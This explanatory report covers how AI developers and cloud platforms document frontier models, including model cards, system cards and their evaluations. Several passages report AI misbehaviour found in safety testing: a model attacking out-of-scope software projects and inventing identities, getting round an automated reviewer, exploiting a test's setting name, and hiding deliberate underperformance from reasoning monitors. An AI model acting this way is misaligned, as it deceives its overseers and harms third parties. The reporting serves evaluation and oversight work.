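# How Frontier AI Models Are Documented by Their Developers and by the Cloud Platforms That Sell Them

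## What model cards, system cards and cloud catalogue pages are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release. Its developer, the company that trains and first releases it, normally publishes a model card or system card, a document that covers what the model can do, how the company tested it and where it fails. Many customers use the model only through a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that sells access to models on its own infrastructure. The platform maintains its own page on each model it offers. Platforms have various names for this page; "catalogue page" is a neutral one. A model sold this way usually has at least two descriptions, both from companies that earn money when people use it.

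Researchers developed model cards and system cards between 2018 and 2022 for systems much smaller than today's frontier models. Some features of the documents that now look odd make sense only in light of that history.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a one- to two-page record to it. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so many people date it to that year.

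They complained that organizations adopting machine-learning software could not find out beforehand for whom it worked badly. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered such failures only after the products were in use. If vendors had to publish separate results for each group, they would first have to measure them.

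The proposed card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a small model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What belongs in it | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; 2018; version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended Use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photos, details for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
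| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Results by age and gender; race, skin type, camera and lighting also relevant, but absent from the data |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, at a decision threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
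| Training Data | The same detail as for evaluation data, where possible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and gender, with confidence intervals |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns | No data on race or skin type; gender only as male or not male |

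Even in this simple example, breaking the results down by group revealed two problems that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning that when it reported a smile on an older man's face, it was wrong unusually often. It also had a higher false negative rate for men overall, meaning it missed a larger share of their real smiles.

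The paper's other example was a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but its fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a model's card needs updating with every release, since a description of version 1 would badly mislead a user of version 5.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" presents the model card as a format for any trained model, but the format fits classifiers best. A smile detector does one job and gives one of two answers, each of which can be marked right or wrong, so anyone with labelled test photos can count its errors group by group. Classifiers were also the systems whose failures people were documenting in 2018. A general-purpose language model is harder to document this way. Its developer cannot list the uses in advance, most of its answers have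 no single correct label to compare them with, and some of the worst outcomes arise when a user deliberately seeks them. The "Intended Use" entry, which is easy to fill in for a smile detector, becomes either very vague or very long for a model that writes software, summarizes contracts and answers questions about illness.

The original model card proposal made two allowances that matter for later documentation. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a full account of the training data might be impossible, for instance when the data is proprietary, and asked instead for basic details about how groups are distributed in it. They also wrote that the Model Details section should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. A developer can therefore withhold both its techniques and a full account of its data and still claim to follow the format. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged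 that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creators' honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, and they recommended outside audits as a complement.

Two types of document related to the model card date from the same year. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet that records why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is good for, much like the datasheet that accompanies every electronic component. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM, proposes a supplier's voluntary declaration of the purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance of a finished AI service that customers call over the cloud.

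### From the model to the system

Arnold and colleagues at IBM distinguished between a model and a service because one service can contain several models. For example, a tool that translates speech in one language into speech in another needs speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, and perhaps tone analysis, none of which the customer sees. They pointed out that safe components can form an unsafe system, and that an engineer may also be able to build a safe system from unsafe components. Separate documents for each model would not show either case.

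Meta took up the same problem with what it called a "system card", and in February 2022 it published a prototype for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image-recognition model may be used in one system to flag harmful content and in another to recommend posts. A model card would describe the recognition but not what each system does with the result. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, sets out the design in more detail. The card starts with a diagram of the whole system, and readers can follow one example input step by step to the final ranking. They can also click through from the diagram to a model card for each component, so a system card in this sense depends on model cards.

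In *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022), Gursoy and Kakadiaris used "system card" to mean a scorecard that presents the results of an audit against 56 criteria. AI developers did not adopt this meaning.

They adopted OpenAI's kind of system card instead. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2, and then, in 2023, the *GPT-4 System Card*. A footnote in the GPT-4 card credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and explains that the system includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Meta had documented several models working together, whereas OpenAI documented essentially one model and the safeguards that limit its misuse. The card covers what could go wrong, from false statements to help with weapons, and what OpenAI did about it. To show the effect of this work, OpenAI compared an early version of the model that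 had minimal safety measures with the one it launched.

The distinction between model and system has practical consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI tested it on screenshots of text requests that it should refuse, and reached its internal target of 100% refusals by combining the model's own training with a separate refusal system. A customer who received the model without the refusal system could not assume the same result.

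A more recent case is the card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it describes as "two configurations" of one new model. Fable 5 is intended for general use. During testing, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat application, and said it was working on the problem in training for future releases. A system prompt is a standing instruction that an application gives the model before the user types anything, so the change helps only people who use claude.ai. A company that builds a different application on the same model writes its own system prompt and would need to know about the weakness.

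By 2026 the typical system card has become a long report on a model, its safeguards, the developer's tests and the reasons for releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long and covers coding and research ability, honesty, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files, signs of deception or sabotage, and the possible welfare of the model. It also reports the tests for dangerous capabilities that Anthropic's safety framework requires. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds one.

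The two names are still used inconsistently. According to the changelog for that same document, on February 6, 2026 Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on page 13. An entry four days later referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card", although Anthropic calls it a system card elsewhere in the document. In a copy of June 23, 2026, the menu of Anthropic's developer documentation lists the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 system cards under "Model cards".

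The official definition of a system card does not fit every document that carries the name. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes a system card in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) as a disclosure about how an entire AI system, often a series of models working together, performs a specific task. NTIA cites Meta, which uses the term in this sense. The Opus 4.6 card, however, contains mostly test results for one model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 comes closer to NTIA's definition. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* notes that the product consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chose between them and smaller fallback models, and that OpenAI concentrated its evaluations on particular models within that set. TAIRC sensibly advises readers to ignore the label and check which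 model or system the document covers, and which version.

### The supply chain and the catalogue page

At its full length, the path from the people who train a model to the people who rely on it has four stages:

developer → cloud platform → downstream provider → end user

A downstream provider is a company that builds its own product on another company's model. It calls the model through an endpoint, which is a network address plus a model identifier. The end user sees only the finished product and may not know which model it uses.

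The path is often shorter, because developers also sell access directly and run their own applications, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft train models as well as selling other companies'. A provider using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, doesn't need a platform. A model can also reach customers by several paths at once. *Mythos 5 just got released*, in the newsletter Natural20, reports that customers could get Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

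The information people need depends on their role. The cloud platform needs to know exactly which version it is hosting, which safeguards come with the model, which it must supply itself, and what conditions of use it must pass on to customers. The downstream provider probably needs to know the most: the intended and excluded uses, the model's known weaknesses in the provider's field, the identifier to put in its code, and the terms on data. For example, Natural20 reports that Fable 5 came with a requirement to retain data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which a hospital or law firm would want to know before signing a contract.

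The provider's staff may also struggle to use the documentation they get. Arnold and colleagues observed in 2018 that data scientists mostly build AI services while ordinary software developers mostly consume them, and argued that this gap in expertise calls for something standardized, like a food label. The current system card is very different. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's page about Anthropic's card, lists the original at 319 pages and provides a short summary. A small company that wants to use the model responsibly has to summarize the card itself or trust someone else's summary.

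End users need much less information, but they need it in plain words and at the right moment. The best example in these documents is Be My Eyes, an organization that makes tools for visually impaired people. In March 2023 it began work with OpenAI on an assistant that uses GPT-4V to describe photos from a blind person's phone. It tested the tool with nearly 200 people at first and with 16,000 by September. Testers found that the model made errors with complete confidence, such as listing a menu item that was not there. Be My Eyes therefore tells its users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and never to let it replace a white cane or a guide dog. Few of those users will ever read the card in which OpenAI judged GPT-4V unfit for any medical function, but the warning reached them because Be My Eyes turned it into practical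 advice. OpenAI also learned from the testers' complaints what to fix.

That kind of translation depends on the middle company's goodwill and attention. Some downstream providers write their own document. Red Hat, a software company, has published a system card for its customer chatbot that describes the chatbot's components, data sources and scope. If nobody writes one, the end user has only the developer's card. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley told NTIA that long model cards and system cards are important but do not serve the needs of users and affected communities.

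The catalogue page belongs to the second stage of the chain. It mainly shows customers how to find and call a given model on a given platform. For a downstream provider that buys through a cloud, it may well be the first description of the model anyone on the team reads, and perhaps the only one. Amazon and Google also call this page a "model card", so a developer who searches for the model card of a Claude model can land on a cloud platform's page and mistake it for Anthropic's report, which has a different scope. Amazon uses another name, AI Service Card, for documents on the uses and limits of its own AI services. AWS (2022) introduced these with cards for face matching, identity documents and speech transcription.

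Outsiders who have to judge a model, such as buyers, safety raters and public institutes, can learn little from the documents' titles. They have to ask who wrote each document, what its author left out, and what they can safely conclude from all the documents together.

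## How a developer produces a system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, with a system card of more than 190 pages. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released that model. Both companies follow roughly the same steps. Each uses its safety framework to determine which dangerous capabilities to look for. Staff then test several versions of the model, and outside organizations get access to some of them. Senior people decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes the card with it. The company then issues corrections to the card, sometimes within days.

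### From the safety framework to the tests

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both define thresholds, which are capability levels at which the company thinks a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic considered whether Opus 5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, do damage in a high-stakes setting if it were misaligned, or automate research. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines a High and a Critical level for each. It placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity (the first of its models to reach that level), High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

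When a threshold is written in words, staff have to choose a task that stands in for the dangerous activity and a score that counts as alarming. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Human virologists averaged 22.1% on it. Anthropic calls a model's result notable once it reaches that average, while OpenAI sets its cutoff at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Opus 5 scored 59% and Astra about 56%, so both models exceeded both cutoffs, but a weaker model could exceed only Anthropic's.

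Thresholds for more advanced dangers are less certain. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests with Astra and wrote that setting a threshold for each was difficult. It settled on preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored below all of them. At the same time, OpenAI retired an older test that asked the model to find the one protein among five candidates that binds to a target. The model was not told how many of the five would bind, but some interim versions inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this flaw, because readers could not have guessed it from the earlier results alone.

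The thresholds also change. Between its cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the old wording, a model crossed it by significantly helping threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model has to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic prints both versions side by side, calls the change a clarification, and believes its earlier arguments would hold under either. The new threshold seems higher in one respect, because replacing a leading specialist looks harder than helping a team that already has experts. But it is lower in another, because the old text referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and the new one also covers comparable damage. If "does not cross the threshold" appears in both cards, it refers to two different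 thresholds.

Anthropic also allows itself to say less about whether a model crosses a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place, because the answer then matters less to the decision. For example, it was not fully certain whether Opus 5 can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so it assumed the model can and applied the corresponding safeguards.

### Which version of the model the results describe

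Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, at various points in training. They also make a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards to let testers see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic's Opus 5 card states that its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless otherwise specified.

The biology chapter is one exception. There Anthropic ran the automated tests on several snapshots and on the helpful-only version, and reported the highest score. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model could do. But the 59% on virology may then come from a version no customer will use, and a reader who skips the methods would probably assume it describes the product.

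Refusals also make a model look less capable than it is, because it gets no marks for a dangerous question it refuses to answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, and treated that as the result that mattered. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excluded refused questions from its calculation. The "refusal-adjusted" scores from OpenAI in the card are therefore calculated differently from the "refusal-corrected" scores from SecureBio.

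Comparisons with older models need similar care. OpenAI notes that its figures for models already on the market may describe later versions than those it tested at launch. The gain the Astra card shows over an earlier generation can therefore differ from the gain a reader would calculate by comparing the two models' launch-day cards.

### In-house tests and outside testers

Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. The main objection to system cards as evidence is that the company that wants to sell the model also chooses the tests, sets the score that counts as alarming, picks the model version, writes up the results and decides on release. These steps involve many judgement calls, and the company has a commercial reason to make each of them in its own favour, which can bias a system card even if nobody falsifies anything.

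Developers reply by pointing to outside testing, which comes in weaker and stronger forms. In the weaker form, an outsider supplies or grades a test that the developer runs. For example, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave Anthropic an RNA design task it had already given to 57 people in the field. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on the task, and Dyno graded the output with the rubric it had used for the human candidates. Dyno has never published the sequences, so they are unlikely to have been in Opus 5's training data.

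In the stronger form of outside review, the outsider gets access to the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and also examined its alignment. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi relays the institute's finding that the model performed broadly like Mythos 5, though modestly worse. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists UK AISI and Andon Labs as outside testers. It also reports on a one-week live bug bounty for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads while working.

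OpenAI's card for Astra gives a fuller picture of who tested what:

| Tester | Subject | Access | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Alignment, and how well others can monitor the model's reasoning | Limited time for the monitoring tests, some left unfinished | Simulated attacks on out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
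| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, plus two with safeguards | Astra refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | Isolated environments without public internet | 86 of 226 challenges solved in one suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | A version with safeguards | Estimated attack success of 8.5% over 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
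| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's refusals | A testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked an attempt | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

Apollo is the only tester for which OpenAI gives a duration in days. OpenAI does not name the four firms that tested for jailbreaks or say how long they had, so their clean result is hard to assess. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then added mitigations.

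UK AISI, an outside tester, found misbehaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had not. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a decoy system planted outside its assigned task, and it never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked one of its commands. OpenAI concluded that Astra respects boundaries better than its predecessor. UK AISI modelled its test on real cases in which AI models had attacked open-source software projects. Astra had a hard cybersecurity exercise to solve, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra wrote malicious code for a project outside the exercise or made up identities to win the trust of the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

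Everything in that test was simulated, and Astra often suspected this. UK AISI notes that the evidence would be much weaker if the model attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, a possibility UK AISI was still investigating when the card came out. Even so, someone who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have been more reassured than the evidence allows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary from the same day, reports the improvement in alignment but not the supply-chain result, which readers have to find in the full card.

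Apollo's results show how short access can limit what a test establishes. Astra's rate of false labels was only 17 in 10,000, but at the highest reasoning setting the model also expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that its low figures were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI included this conclusion in the card.

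In cybersecurity, OpenAI's own experts found more than the outside testers at Irregular did. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, with up to 64 subordinate agents and no expert guidance. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working exploit for a browser build that lacked some protections. It adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. The kernel exploit took less than 12 hours. Differences in time and computing power may explain part of the gap between the two groups' results.

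This counts against the crudest version of the objection. OpenAI published the more alarming result and put its own model in the top danger category. It also reported that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. In one test, OpenAI told its models to underperform on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but under 11% with Astra. Admissions like these go against the company's interests, so they deserve more trust than its reassuring conclusions, which serve those interests.

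### The release decision and what stays unpublished

Outside testing does not address the second half of the objection, that the company also makes the decisions. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic describes the last steps of its risk assessment. Subject experts write up their findings and ask for internal feedback. The material then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how the new model affects the company's most recent Risk Report.

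Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, separate from its system cards, that covers all its models and discusses the safeguards in depth. A system card covers one new model and how it changes the overall risk assessment. Readers need both documents to see Anthropic's full argument for why the risk is acceptable.

Developers also point to their review of drafts in reply, but this looks weaker than the outside testing. Anthropic describes only internal feedback. The alignment chapters of the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards each have a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". Claude may well catch errors and overstatements, but its approval cannot count as independent because Anthropic made it.

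OpenAI staff write an internal Safeguards Report. A Safety Advisory Group uses it to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The public card summarizes the report but omits details that might help attackers. OpenAI also withheld the names of the browser and the operating system that Astra broke into, since users may not have patched them yet. It has not published its three detailed scenarios of biological attack either, although it showed them to selected third parties for comment. These are good reasons for secrecy, but the public still cannot read the full report that informed the decision that the safeguards are sufficient.

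Release is also rarely a single yes or no. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership was deciding who would get which level of access as much as whether to launch. After internal testing began to suggest that the model had dangerous cyber capability, OpenAI required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted it at first even inside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, written shortly before launch, promised test details in the system card and said that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

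As both companies describe the process, no outside tester has a vote. Outsiders can examine the card once it is public. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and judges how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. Reviewers who have only the document can find gaps and inconsistencies in it, but they cannot rerun the tests.

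### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Readers need an earlier card to understand much of the Opus 5 card. Anthropic had already assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. It concludes that the risk from Opus 5 is also very low, because Fable 5 is at least as capable overall and Opus 5 shows no new worrying tendencies or greater ability to act covertly that would undermine the earlier assessment. For biology, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the other configuration of the model behind Fable 5.

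For a model that does not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip its most laborious investigations. With Opus 5, it skipped sessions in which experts try to get dangerous biological help from the model, dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. OpenAI also skipped the tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. That seems reasonable, since developers would learn little from repeating costly human trials on a weaker model.

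All of this depends on Opus 5 being weaker than Mythos 5 in the respect that matters, and the automated biology tests did not show that. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and slightly better on some tests, such as the virology questions, where it scored 59% against 56%. Anthropic therefore turned to other evidence. It gave each model 24 hours and a notional campaign budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. In one attempt, it gave up on distinguishing the two proteins and ended with 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and stopped responding for the last eight hours.

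These striking failures come from only three attempts, one by Mythos 5 and two by an early snapshot of Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that it has not run such experiments at scale. Further training or a better prompt might also cure Opus 5's habit of endless checking, and its scores on the narrower tests already match those of Mythos 5.

Anthropic's reasoning is also somewhat circular. It says it limited itself to automated tests because Opus 5 does not go beyond Mythos 5, and refers the reader to its conclusions for the reasons. Those conclusions rest on the automated tests and the handful of protein experiments. Expert sessions or an uplift trial would have been the best check on Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5, but Anthropic used that judgement to justify leaving them out. The conclusion may well be right, but there is less evidence for it than a reader might expect from a 190-page document.

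A reader of such a card has to check the earlier one to see whether Anthropic did the full set of tests there. Some descriptions of method, including the detailed accounts of the virology tasks, are also found only in older cards. A card may also refer to more than one earlier model. For the risk from misaligned systems, the Opus 5 card refers to Fable 5 and to a risk update for a still earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

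The safeguards have to match too. Opus 5 has the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. An assessment of Fable 5's safeguards therefore covers Opus 5's as well, apart from the restriction that Anthropic loosened.

Finally, the earlier assessment may be out of date. The Opus 5 card dates from July. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's August 2026 Risk Report and to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone who relies on the Opus 5 card's judgement of "very low" should check what Anthropic has since written about the models on which that judgement depends.

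### Corrections after launch

Developers correct their cards after publication and list the changes in a changelog near the front. Most entries are small. On February 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout the Claude Opus 4.6 card to specify which version of that computer-use test it had run. On February 10, it changed the score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. The February 17 entry includes another revised score.

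On February 10, Anthropic also corrected a quotation in the Opus 4.6 card. The card had quoted a commitment Anthropic made with Opus 4.5 as covering "all future models" that exceed Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models" to match the original wording. The first version of the card had therefore described a broader promise than the company had made. On the same day, Anthropic added links to its Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, which it had just published and which was not available when the card launched.

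Changing a few words can also affect how readers should interpret a result. On June 3, six days after releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the section on setups with several agents working together. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so the budget determines how much work the model can put into a problem. A customer who pays by the token would want to know that the agents had no limit.

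Anthropic made the most serious of these corrections in November 2025. It had written in the Opus 4.5 card that the only data from the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 used to train the model was the public training set, but the training data also included data from the public test set. The card's chart had shown scores on the public test set, and Anthropic replaced them with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. Without the correction, readers could have credited the model's ability for scores that training on the test set may have raised. Anthropic stated the error plainly in the changelog, which is more useful than a silent fix.

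OpenAI's changelog for Astra lists corrections and additions. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also removed a comparison chart that it considered confusing. On September 22, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The entry does not give the old scores, so a reader cannot tell from it how large the error was. That month, OpenAI also added appendices to the document on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on an agent product called dots.

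OpenAI updated several alignment tests for the appendix but kept the original results in the main text. As a result, one part of the card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tries to get around the automated reviewer in 5% of runs, and another part reports 7.3%. Both figures are correct for their version of the test, so anyone who quotes one needs to specify the version.

Old copies can also confuse readers. Anthropic's file server has held at least three versions of the Opus 4.6 card at separate addresses: one without a changelog, one with entries up to February 10 and one with entries up to February 17. A link saved on launch day can lead to the uncorrected version, which has no changelog, so readers can't tell from its first pages that the card was later changed.

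## How developers' cards differ in content, detail and timing

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between November 9 and 18, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The companies' documents are hard for a buyer to compare line by line because each company divides its material differently, uses different words for its conclusions and tests under different conditions. The documents are most alike in what they leave out, above all the training data and computing power used.

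Some companies also publish something other than one long system card. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google had described its Gemini 3 Pro in three documents, and Meta had published a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its Muse Spark. Both models have successors by now, but together with two of the cards from Anthropic and OpenAI they show the main forms:

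| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 3 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A system card, plus a periodic Risk Report on all models | A system card with appendices on other products, plus a short safety overview | A model card, a safety-framework report and a methodology supplement | One report |
| Length | About 193 pages | 70 pages before the chapter on dangerous capabilities | A short card, with most of the argument in the framework report | Long, with appendices, scorecards and confidence intervals |
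| Finding on biology | Treated as able to help with known weapons, but not as a substitute for a leading specialist in novel ones | High, the level below Critical | No critical level reached in any area | Chemistry and biology probably high-risk before safeguards |
| What the finding describes | Capability, with a separate statement of remaining risk | Capability, with a separate judgement on safeguards | Capability | Risk before safeguards and after them |
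| Deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A 41-page alignment chapter | About 50 pages on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning | Harmful manipulation is one of the risk areas | A section of behavioural tests |
| Weaknesses reported | States uncertain answers with confidence | Its written reasoning helps monitors less than its predecessor's did | Known issues, listed in the model card | Elevated catastrophic risks before safeguards |

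OpenAI and Anthropic assess different things in their biology findings. OpenAI's "High" for Astra describes what the model could do. Anthropic's "low but still not negligible" for Opus 5 describes the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons that it thinks remains with safeguards in place. The two models had similar scores on the virology questions, but a reader who treated "High" and "low" as opposites would conclude that Opus 5 is far less capable in biology. Meta avoids this confusion by reporting both capability and remaining risk. It judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in Meta AI, its own assistant, so a company that wanted to run the model elsewhere could not rely on that judgement.

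The companies also allocate pages differently. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gives 43 pages to the model's performance on coding, mathematics and other work, 29 to its possible welfare, and 12 to chemical and biological testing. In the Astra card, OpenAI does not cover dangerous capabilities until page 71. In the card for its next flagship, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI covers them right after the opening sections. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, finds the biology material on pages 7 to 22. The new order is an improvement because tests for dangerous capabilities determine which safeguards a model needs.

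### One long card or several documents

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is a summary for the public. It covers intended uses, limitations, safety performance and known issues, and reports Google's conclusion that the model did not reach any Critical Capability Level, a threshold in Google's safety framework. Only the framework report explains what those levels are and why Google considered the model fit to deploy. The methodology supplement matters because some of the scores Google gives for rival models come from the rivals themselves, not from tests Google ran under the same conditions.

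Samadi does not think this arrangement is worse in principle than a single long report, and says it could even be clearer if readers have a stable way to navigate the documents. It becomes a problem when the short card circulates without the evidence, which seems likely to happen often because the short card is the document people will link to and read to the end.

A single long document has the opposite problem. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a regular reviewer of these cards skimmed the parts of the very long Claude Fable 5 card that had changed little since Anthropic's three previous cards. If a regular reviewer has to skim, a purchasing department will too. Samadi adds that a very complete report can make readers confident before they have understood the limits of its tests.

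Even when a developer publishes long cards, a model's documentation can also be split across several documents. OpenAI first described GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card on September 22. On October 7, it published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on updated versions of both. A Luna customer has to know that the first description is in the Astra card, and then work out which document covers the version they use.

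A card would probably work best if it opened with a short section that states each threshold in plain words, gives the result and links to the evidence. The Astra card's seven-point overview comes close, but it omits the supply-chain result, which shows that even a good summary depends on what the company chooses to include.

### From a score to a decision

A score of 60% on a biology test means little by itself. To judge the company's decision, a reader also needs to know what score would have counted as dangerous, and why.

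OpenAI gives numerical cutoffs for many of its biology tests. The GPT-6.2 card also groups the tests into those that bear on the High level, those that bear on Critical, and "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results could have changed the model's classification. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that performance slipped slightly on the High tests and improved slightly on the Critical ones. OpenAI classified the model as High. Mowshowitz doubts that it belongs at Critical but is not certain, partly because he worries that models may deliberately underperform when they suspect they are being tested.

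Some of OpenAI's newer tests are explicitly exploratory. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to a description Turner quotes. The model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to come up with new computational methods in biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These tests are closer than a quiz to what worries people about an expert assistant, but nobody yet knows what score on them should cause alarm.

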